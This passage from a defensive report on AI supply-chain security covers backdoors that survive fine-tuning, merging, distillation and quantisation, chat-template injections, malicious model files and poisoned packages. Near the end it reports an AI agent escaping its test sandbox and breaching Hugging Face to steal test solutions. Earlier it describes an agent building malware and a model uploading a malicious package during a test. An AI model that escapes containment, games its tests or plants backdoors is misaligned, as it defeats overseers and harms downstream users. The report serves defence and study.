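All these experiments used one model and one simulated environment, and some of the results may depend on how the researchers built the backdoors. Their agents announced each trigger with a fixed phrase before acting, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. When the defender added a second backdoor with the same type of trigger as the original, the original action never persisted. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the shared phrase, which the second backdoor connects to a new action. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't match its type on purpose.

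Small changes in the attacker's preparation also affected whether a backdoor survived. The researchers replanted five of the backdoors that had survived best, using examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defender's first step erased four of the five. In an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, 40 per cent of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded after fine-tuning, twice the rate in the stricter version.

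The 56 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast for another model. A safer conclusion is that the first step alone is unreliable, since it often failed under conditions the defender largely controlled. Evidence for the second step is encouraging but narrower, and Huang and colleagues did not test it on backdoors that an attacker had strengthened to survive further training.

### Merging models and adding adapters

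Developers can also combine several fine-tuned versions of the same base model without further training. The usual methods take the differences between each version's weights and the base weights, scale them and add them together. If three models are averaged equally, a backdoor in one of them enters the combined model at a third of its original strength.

This dilution can be enough to disable an ordinary backdoor. When Yuan, Xu and colleagues merged a backdoored version of Llama-3-8B with two clean ones (*Merge Hijacking*, 2025), the attack success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero under all four merging methods they tried. *BadJudge* (2025) also attributes the protection to dilution, which works when the compromised model's share is small. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakening in image models. But a backdoor that Yuan and colleagues designed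 to withstand merging kept a success rate between 91.8 and 100 per cent.

Merging can also activate a backdoor. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced models that refused all 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. After being merged with one or two clean models, they complied with 86 to 96 per cent of the requests that contained the trigger. The effect appeared in three model families and with three merging methods. The original weights lie close to a boundary between refusing and complying, and adding the clean models' weight changes pushes them across it.

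Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to put a model so close to that boundary, so an attacker has to do it deliberately. But the attack still gets past developers who check each model separately and then trust the merged one. One detection method was little better than chance at telling triggered requests from ordinary ones in the separate models, but it distinguished them well in the merged models. Developers who merge models therefore have to test the result as a new model.

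Adding an adapter to its base model is also called merging, but it does not dilute a backdoor. The software adds the adapter's changes to the base weights at full strength, so the merged model behaves as the base model did with the adapter loaded, including any backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably put backdoors into adapters, and notes that people often deploy downloaded adapters after little more than a quick check.

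A backdoored adapter may leave measurable signs. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares adapters for Llama-3.1-8B by how far they shift the internal activity associated with refusing a request. Five backdoored adapters all shifted it much more than a clean one did. With only one clean adapter tested, it is hard to know how many others would also shift it this much.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher generated, or it can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The second method needs more access to the teacher and passes on much more information.

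De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six existing backdoored models into student models by matching probabilities on a popular set of instructions. Every student showed the planted behaviour on fewer than 6 per cent of triggered inputs. Some of the teachers' backdoors were already weak, but even the strongest fell from 93.3 per cent in the teacher to 2.0 per cent in the student. The triggers were rare or absent in the instructions, so the students had almost nothing to learn them from. When the researchers designed a trigger with parts that occur in ordinary text, up to about 60 per cent of attacks on the students succeeded.

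*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger of this kind to compare the two methods. The teachers refused 99 to 100 per cent of triggered requests. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused at most 3 per cent. Students that learned to match the teachers' probabilities on the same kind of ordinary instructions refused between 19 and 85.5 per cent, although their training included no examples of the backdoor in action.

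The difference arises because text records only the words the teacher chose. A common word from the trigger may make a refusal slightly more probable without producing one, and only the probabilities show this. The number lists of Clarke and colleagues did pass on a backdoor through text, but those lists included the trigger itself. Distilling from text therefore protects against the backdoors tested so far, as long as the trigger stays out of the prompts.

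### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Quantisation rounds weights, so different models can become identical. In a simple scheme with step size *s*, a weight *w* becomes

$$\hat{w} = s \times \text{round}(w/s)$$

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, so if the step is 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Moving billions of weights within their rounding intervals can change how the full-precision model behaves without changing the quantised model. A publisher can therefore release a full-precision model that behaves normally but misbehaves once it is quantised.

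Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* with two models of about 1.2 billion parameters that translate English into Ukrainian. After quantisation, the models confused friendly and hostile forces in military messages. The researchers measured no such errors at full precision, but quantised versions reversed up to 85.02 per cent of identifications. They used synthetic messages with regular wording, which may have made the reversal easier to teach than with real ones.

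Quantisation triggers this backdoor and no prompt can, so testing the full-precision file misses it. In the assistant's case, the research group could publish such a file and the volunteer could quantise it in good faith. The company would then run weights that behave differently from any that had been tested.

However, this backdoor is easier to catch than most once the engineers test the right file, because it needs no secret phrase. The translation errors occur on ordinary messages, though an overall quality score may hardly change when one word in a sentence is wrong. Dardini and colleagues found that the planted behaviour survived some quantisation methods better than others, and that the pattern differed between models and did not simply follow the number of bits. A clean result for an 8-bit version doesn't rule out the backdoor in the 4-bit version, so the engineers need to test the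 exact file the assistant will load.

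## How can the files shipped with the weights carry an attack?

A model repository usually contains several files besides the weights, and software that uses the model reads some of them. An attacker can copy a reputable model, leave its weights unchanged and put the attack in another file. Some of these attacks run code on the user's computer when a program loads the model. Others change the model's input or output each time someone uses it.

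| Part of the repository | Its normal purpose | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file in pickle format | Stores the weights | Run code on loading |
| Python files | Define a model design that the loading software lacks | Run code on loading |
| Configuration file | Describes the model's design and settings | Direct the loader to the attacker's Python files |
| Computation graph, in formats that include one | Lists the operations the model performs | Change the output when a trigger appears |
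| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Add instructions during use |

Checking a model's weights reveals little about the other files in its repository. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and contained a script that downloaded password-stealing malware. The script was a separate file, so even a perfect test of the weights would have missed it. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

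### Pickle and safetensors

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved Python objects. Some instructions import a function by name and call it, because many kinds of object can't be rebuilt otherwise. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands. Those commands run with the program's permissions while the file is loading, before anyone can test the model's answers.

The danger in a pickle file comes from instructions to call a function. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* prints an example of a malicious pickle that would be harmless, because it stores a destructive command as ordinary text and loading it only returns that text.

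A safetensors file has no such instructions. It holds only the weights, stored in blocks called tensors, and each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. Loading it can't run code unless the loader has a bug. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the loader also rejects a file if the tensors don't fill it exactly. An attacker therefore can't append a program to the end.

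The safetensors format places no limits on the values of the weights, so a safetensors file can store a trained backdoor as easily as a pickle file can. It could also hide a program in the least significant bits of the weights, a technique that dates to 2021. The program does nothing until other code extracts and runs it, and that code could be in another file in the same repository.

### Code supplied by the publisher

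Many developers load models with Hugging Face's transformers library, which includes code for common model designs. If a publisher invents a new design, the repository can include Python files that define it, and the configuration file specifies which ones to use. The loader runs these files only if the user has set `trust_remote_code` to true. That setting lets the code run without being inspected. The code can then do anything the user's program can do, and it can run before the loader reads any weights.

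An AI agent built a repository that used this method and two others. The security company JFrog described the repository on 24 November 2026, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. The repository appeared to contain a fine-tuned Llama model, but its files held a program for stealing credentials. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python code, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template contained code meant to escape the restricted environment in which transformers runs templates.

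Up-to-date software blocked two of the three routes. PyTorch, the library underneath many of these tools, has refused to load such pickle files by default since version 2.6, and the restrictions in transformers stopped the template. Neither protection helps a user who has enabled `trust_remote_code`, and some model servers run templates without restrictions.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that the publisher was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine and published its own API key and database password.

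Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, so a scanner that looks for dangerous pickle files had nothing to find. Hugging Face displayed no warning. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim. Only two of the repositories posed as usable models, while nine were tests of a loader and two were for storing stolen data. The program sent that data to Hugging Face itself, so a company firewall that allows all traffic to the hub would have let it through.

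### When the safeguard failed

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off has not always stopped custom code from running. In July 2026 the security company Zafran published flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models, which is downloaded about seven million times a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. An attacker could therefore run code by getting the library to load something it had not checked.

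- **CVE-2026-44827:** When a user left one setting empty, the loader turned the missing value into a file name and ran any file in the repository with that name. The check did not look for it.
- **CVE-2026-45804:** The library fetched the configuration in one request and loaded the code after another. A publisher who changed the configuration in between, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, could get past the check. This worked only on a first download.
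- **CVE-2026-44513:** This covers three more variants, one of which avoided the check completely when the model was already in a local folder.

Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March. Hugging Face fixed them in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Users who had updated were safe from these flaws well before the July announcement. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers and said Hugging Face had acknowledged it.

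### A backdoor in the computation graph

An attacker can also change the calculation that uses the weights. A model's computation graph is the sequence of operations, such as multiplications and comparisons, that turns an input into an output. Suppose that *f(x)* is the honest model's output for input *x*, and *d(x)* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Extra operations can make the model return

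$$y = (1 - d(x))\,f(x) + d(x)\,b$$

where *b* is the output the attacker wants. Without the trigger, *d(x)* is 0 and the model returns its normal answer. With the trigger, it returns *b*.

The detector *d* can consist entirely of fixed operations, with no learned weights. The model's weights can then match the original's exactly, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor. Fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor in the weights, but it leaves these operations in place. Even retraining the model from scratch would preserve this backdoor if the developer kept the same graph.

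This attack depends on where the graph comes from. ONNX, a format for moving models between different software, stores the graph with the weights, but safetensors and GGUF do not. Software that loads a safetensors file takes the operations from its own library or from the publisher's Python files, and programs that run GGUF models normally have them built in. The document-search assistant's quantised file is therefore unlikely to contain a graph backdoor, but it does contain a chat template.

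### What a chat template does

A language model reads a single continuous text, so a chat template joins the separate messages of a conversation and marks which words came from the user, the model or the system message (the operator's instructions). Most templates are small programs in a language called Jinja2, and the software that runs the model applies them before every reply. GGUF stores the template inside the model file. Repositories with safetensors weights keep it in a separate text file, so using safetensors does not prevent an attack through the template.

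The company's system message might tell the assistant's model to answer only from the passages it receives. The volunteer who made the quantised file could alter the template so that another instruction comes first. An employee would see only the question and the answer. The extra instruction might not appear in the company's logs either, if they record the messages and not the assembled text.

Because Jinja2 can test conditions, the template can add the instruction only when a trigger appears. If *T(m)* is the text that the original template produces from conversation *m*, the altered template *T′* produces

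$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} p + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *p* is the attacker's instruction. Without the trigger, the model reads exactly the same text as before, so its behaviour can't differ from that of the original. A backdoor in the weights rarely achieves this, since training it in also changes how the model handles ordinary inputs.

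Some earlier template attacks ran code on the host computer. In 2024, the widely used package llama-cpp-python had a flaw that allowed this because the package ran templates without restrictions. Running templates in a restricted environment stops such attacks but can't stop a template from adding text, because templates are meant to add text.

### How well altered templates work

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the added instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. In others, it was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. The triggers were polite phrases that a user might type anyway.

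| Measure, averaged over models | Normal conditions | Altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Answers with a visible attacker's link | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with the link hidden in the page's code | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

Neither the trigger nor the altered template had much effect alone. Accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and no model produced the link. The researchers repeated the tests on three models with four inference engines (the programs that run models): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than 5 per cent on average, as expected if every engine gives the model the same text.

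The models were following an instruction that appeared to come from their operator, so these high rates don't depend on any unusual weakness in them. The encoded link, which is harder to produce, worked mainly in larger models. A model that follows system messages more reliably may therefore be more vulnerable.

The results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 60.9 per cent of triggered runs with Mistral-8B, 68.9 per cent with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2 per cent with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8 per cent. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, so Fogel and colleagues do not see its lower rate as a safety property.

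The researchers also tested complete applications. A web-browsing agent sent a customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials without the trigger. A coding agent added a credential-stealing script to a web application and did not mention it in its explanation.

Defences that filter the user's message or the documents an agent reads can't remove an instruction that the template adds afterwards. In a second benchmark, one prompt-based defence reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0 to 36.2 per cent, but the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks. Limiting what the agent may do should work better, since a model can't send card details without a tool for sending them.

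Templates are at least readable. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, so specialists could feasibly review every one. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025), Pillar Security warned that the template displayed online may differ from the one in the downloaded file, so engineers need to read the template in the file they will load. They can also set llama.cpp or Ollama to use a template they have already reviewed.

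### Conditions split between two files

Reading each file separately may not be enough to find an attack. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack from August 2026 that requires two files to match. One is a wrapper, the code that prepares prompts and formats answers, and the other holds the wrapper's settings. The wrapper contains an inconspicuous marker, and the settings file contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the marker and another of the wrapper.

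When the software runs, the wrapper recalculates both fingerprints. If both match, it changes the model's finished answer, for example by adding text at the top. Otherwise, the user gets the normal answer. An investigator who added a line of code to the wrapper to see what it was doing would change its fingerprint and so switch off the behaviour.

Arif and colleagues tested the method with 15 language and vision models, including closed ones. The choice of model makes little difference because the change happens after the model has produced its answer. Calculating the marker's fingerprint requires a secret key that is in neither file, so an attacker who can only publish files would have to find a way to get the key supplied on the computer running the wrapper. Anyone running the wrapper is already running the attacker's code, so the two conditions mainly help to conceal what the code does.

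### The five malicious models of November 2026

By November 2026, chat-template attacks had appeared outside the laboratory. On 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, and Düzgün published the results the next day. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. It read only the beginning and end of each GGUF file, which avoided downloading 2.56 petabytes of weights.

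Malspark found five malicious repositories from two accounts, about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories, after manually excluding research samples and security tests. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF templates on the hub, reports 24 malicious ones among 185,000 models. The two audits may have used different definitions, and either could have missed an instruction that looked harmless.

| | Mir2k account | timdedid account |
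|---|---|---|
| Malicious repositories | 2 | 3 identical copies of one model |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| Malware inside the model file | Yes | No |
| When the template adds its instruction | In every conversation | When the user's message contains "What is" |
| What has to happen next | The user runs a command printed in the reply | An agent with command-line access obeys the instruction |

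Mir2k put a Windows program after the last tensor in each file. A GGUF file's header lists where every tensor begins and ends, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those parts. The extra 11.47 megabytes therefore caused no errors and didn't affect the model's answers. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other file, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

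The program could not start by itself. Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with their original templates and replaced those templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command that would extract the program from the model file and run it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency.

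An engineer who pinned the earlier revision would have avoided the malicious template but still had the dormant program on disk. Anyone who checked only the template before 26 November would have found nothing wrong.

The timdedid models had no program attached, but their template added a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

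The scan's headline figure of more than 2,400 victims is misleading because it counts downloads (2,428), and one person can download a file several times. Nobody knows how many people or their agents ran the command. But downloads rose from 1,502 to 2,428 in a day, almost entirely because of the two Mir2k models, so many people probably received the version with the malicious template.

Reports of Hugging Face's response differ mainly because their writers checked on different days. According to Düzgün, all five repositories were still online on 27 November. According to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled them by 28 November for breaking its content policy, and downloads had reached 2,807. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed through the hub's interface on 29 November that all five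 were disabled. Hugging Face therefore disabled the repositories on 27 or 28 November, within about two days of the scan.

Disabling the repositories did not remove copies elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Its hash matched that of the malicious file.

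## How do software packages and names on model hubs bring in flaws?

The software that loads a model can contain flaws even if every file in the model's repository is clean. Developers install that software by name from public registries, much as they download models by name from a hub. An attacker can change what developers get under a trusted name, or use a name that people mistake for a trusted one. A package can also contain an accidental flaw that attackers later learn to exploit.

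### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's users

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call language models from many providers through one interface. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The attack began in another project, Trivy, a free tool that checks software for security flaws.

1. The attackers abused an automated workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository. It used a setting called `pull_request_target`, according to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. A workflow with this setting can have access to the project's secrets even when an outsider's proposed change starts it.
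2. On 19 March, they used a Trivy service account to publish a poisoned release. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in automated builds. A tag is a movable label, so a project could ask for the same version as before and receive the attackers' code.
3. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy. This gave the attackers the maintainer's PyPI credentials, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.
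4. On 24 March, they used those credentials to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Anyone who installed the package without specifying a version could receive one of them.
5. On the victim's machine, the code looked for more than 50 kinds of secrets, including cloud credentials and the keys used to log in to other servers. Trend Micro also found tools for spreading through a cluster of machines and a program that gave the attackers lasting remote access.

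One of the malicious files was called `litellm_init.pth`. Python can run code from `.pth` files whenever it starts, so any program that ran in a Python installation containing the package would set off the attack, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after about three hours. Snyk puts its normal traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day, which would mean about 425,000 in three hours. Far fewer machines could have been compromised, because many builds ask for an older version and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. But the attackers did not need many victims, since one stolen credential can give them access to another widely used project. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same campaign to a worm on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and to malicious versions of the telnyx package on 27 March.

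LiteLLM's developers used the Trivy scanner to build the package, but the package does not need Trivy to run, so a list of its dependencies would not have included the scanner. If the document-search assistant had used LiteLLM, its engineers could have checked every package in the product without finding Trivy. Pinning LiteLLM to an earlier version would have protected them, although their builds might have failed for a while because PyPI quarantined the old versions too.

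### Other package compromises

An attacker can also exploit the way an installer looks up names. In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept in its own registry. Someone registered the same name on PyPI, and the installer gave that copy priority. Linux users who installed a test version between 25 and 30 December received the copy, which could steal files, including login keys. The team renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. PyTorch's stable releases did not use the package.

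In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of a package from Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how they exploited a template-injection flaw, in which a program treats text from an outsider as instructions. The packages installed hidden cryptocurrency miners. Developers noticed that the version on PyPI did not match the public source code, and two downstream projects separately reported the problem after finding miners in their own applications. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have been enough to detect the attack, because the malicious code was in the package that people installed.

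AI models can also carry out this kind of attack. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test.

### Known vulnerabilities

Most flaws in packages are mistakes. In June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed one in Hugging Face's transformers library that affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026). A malicious configuration file could run an attacker's code when a user loaded a model in the ordinary way, even if the user had left `trust_remote_code` off.

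Ordinary dependency tools handle a flaw like this well once it has an entry in a vulnerability database. But a project pinned to version 5.1 keeps the flaw until somebody changes the pin, so engineers who pin versions also need to check regularly for updates.

The databases are also slow to list flaws. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure took up to 392 days, while developers often discuss a problem publicly much sooner. To find those discussions, the team collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to models there. Only about 1 per cent contained an explicit security term such as "vulnerability". The team then trained a classifier to recognise security problems described in other words, and it identified 312,868 posts, or 14 per cent.

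That total is approximate, since the researchers tested the classifier on only 100 posts, 18 of them about security. They also read a sample of 753 posts and sorted the problems into 32 types. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding stored objects, as with pickle files) were among the most common. These figures measure what developers discuss, so they do not give the share of language-model projects that run a package with a known vulnerability. An incompatible dependency is also often a version conflict that no attacker could exploit.

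### Copied code that no dependency list records

Dependency tools recognise flaws by the package's name and version, so they miss faulty code that developers have copied into a project with a different name. The company Oligo Security found such copied code in inference servers, the programs that run models and answer requests.

The flaw involves ZeroMQ, a library that passes messages between programs. Its Python function `recv_pyobj()` receives a message and immediately unpickles it, which is convenient when the messages come from another part of the same system. But the affected servers did not check who had sent a message, so an attacker who could reach the ZeroMQ connection over the network could run code on the server by sending a malicious pickle.

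Oligo first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in several other servers. The table shows how their developers had responded by November 2025, when The Hacker News (2025) covered the research.

| Inference server | Response |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with a safe data format, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Switched to a newer engine without the flaw by default, May 2025 |
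| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | Added a check on the origin of messages, May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with a safe data format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Acknowledged the problem, but fixed it only partly |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research project) | Did not fix it |

SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", which is the clearest evidence of copying. Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo reports similar code in Nvidia's server but gives no direct evidence that it was copied. Nvidia's developers could have made the same mistake on their own, because the function's documentation rarely warns about the risk.

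When vLLM's developers fixed their version, the copy in SGLang stayed unchanged. A company running SGLang would have received no alert from the vLLM entry in a vulnerability database, because its manifest might not mention vLLM.

Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks, also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in commercial use, but ZeroMQ has many other uses. An open connection is dangerous in this way only if the program behind it unpickles the data it receives. Companies can reduce the risk without waiting for a fix by blocking outside access to these connections.

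### Imitation repositories

Anyone can imitate a model on Hugging Face without breaking into anything, because a repository's name combines the publisher's account name with a model name. An imitator can open an account and reuse a familiar model name. HiddenLayer reported that the publisher of the May 2026 Open-OSS repository described earlier had also copied the description of OpenAI's real model almost word for word.

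High download counts made that repository look trustworthy. It reached first place on the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer said in its advisory, as quoted by longform.social, that both figures were almost certainly inflated. Because attackers can fake these numbers, buyers can't rely on popularity as a sign of safety.

A larger campaign began in September 2026. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are useful for mining cryptocurrency. The malicious code ran only if the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`.

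The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The hub's automatic scanners missed the script because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the script was ordinary Python code.

Researchers discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. By the time Antipov's report came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy was still available under another account.

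The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for the most popular one, but Pluto warns that the total is not the number of infected servers. Few downloads seem to have led to long periods of mining, since the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. In one case, nine machines that probably belonged to the same cluster started mining together and stopped about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had noticed.

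### Names that pass to a new owner

A careful engineer can spot an imitation by its wrong account name, but this check fails if an attacker takes over the right name. When somebody deletes an account on Hugging Face, its name becomes available again, and a new owner can recreate the old repositories under the same names. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, tested what happens to products that still use those names.

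The warning signs depend on how the original owner closed the account. If the owner deleted the models along with it, programs that try to download them get an error, and somebody will probably investigate. If the owner first moved the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so downloads keep working even after the old account is deleted. But if an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model, the redirect stops and programs silently receive the attacker's version. This could happen after an ordinary company takeover in which the buyer moves the models and closes the old account.

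Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, found that two cloud services for running models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one abandoned account name from each service's catalogue and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the models through the two services, they gained control of the environments that ran them. On Google's service, this was a container with limited access to the rest of the system. On Microsoft's, they had the same permissions as the deployed model's endpoint, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's cloud account.

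They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that used names an attacker could register. Some of these names were default settings, which a user might never see. Kaggle, another Google platform, also offered several vulnerable models. Someone who gets a model from one of these catalogues may not know that it came from Hugging Face.

After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for abandoned models and blocking the deployment of any it finds. This protects users of Google's catalogue, but not programs that download models directly from the hub. As of September 2025, the researchers considered the underlying problem unsolved.

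Pinning a model to a specific revision works well against recreated repositories. The revision's hash depends on its contents, so an attacker who recreates a repository can't in practice put different files behind the old hash. A pinned program either gets the original files or reports an error. A company can also keep its own copy of the model so that it doesn't need to download it again. Few of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined specified a model version, so most of them would have accepted whatever files were currently available under the model's name.

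### Datasets made of web links

The domain names that some datasets rely on can change hands in the same way. As described earlier, when a dataset is a list of links to pictures, an attacker can buy lapsed domains on the list and replace the pictures there. Researchers call this split-view poisoning. Even if the people who compiled the dataset checked the pictures, each user gets whatever the sites contain on the day of the download.

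One domain can host thousands of pictures, which keeps the cost low. At the price given earlier for LAION-400M, about 60 dollars to poison 0.01 per cent, an attacker gets roughly 40,000 of its 400 million pictures for 0.15 cents each. The attacker then has to wait for somebody to download the dataset again, because copies made before the purchase don't change. Two companies can therefore train on nominally the same dataset, and only the one that downloaded it after the purchase gets the poisoned pictures.

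The compilers can publish a hash of each picture with its address, and users can discard any picture that no longer matches. This catches every replacement but also discards pictures that a site has only resized or compressed. The loss grows as the dataset ages, and developers who want as much data as possible have a reason to skip the check.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

All of these precautions depend on the hub delivering the files its publishers uploaded. In July 2026, an intruder got into part of the system that Hugging Face uses to run its hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit flaws in the automatic processing of uploaded datasets and run code on one of the company's machines. From there, the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

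Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion, but not which model powered it. Later that month, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agent was OpenAI's. OpenAI had been testing the agent's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The agent escaped from its test environment through an unknown flaw in the system that supplied it with software packages, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, which it had guessed were on the hub.

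The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and reached the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code. Someone with that access might have been able to alter libraries such as transformers, as well as models. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. It was more cautious about hosted content, saying that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users run on the hub.

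The later timeline was more definite. The agent had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and Hugging Face said that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. The company based this on about 17,600 recovered actions, matched against its own records. It had decoded most, but not all, of the agent's encrypted commands. Tampering is also less likely because the agent's apparent goal was to pass the test, and altering other people's models would not have helped it do that.

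A company that downloaded a model before 9 July can check whether the hub's version has since changed by comparing it with its own copy. Anyone who first downloaded the model later would need a hash or signature from the publisher that the intruder could not have changed.

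## How do models and datasets go out of date unnoticed?

A component can become a problem even if nobody tampers with it, because it can go stale. This happens in four main ways.

| What happens upstream | What the product goes on using |
|---|---|
| The publisher releases corrected weights | The old weights |
| The developers fix the model in their own code repository but not on the hub | The unfixed copy on the hub |
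| The makers of a dataset withdraw it | Copies of the dataset, or models trained on it |
| A provider retires or changes a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers | The same model name, which now fails or leads to a different model |

### Measuring lag

A component's lag is the time between the release in use and the newest suitable one:

$$\text{lag} = \text{date of newest suitable release} - \text{date of release in use}$$

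A newer release isn't suitable if it is too large for the company's server, has a licence the company can't accept or fails the product's tests.

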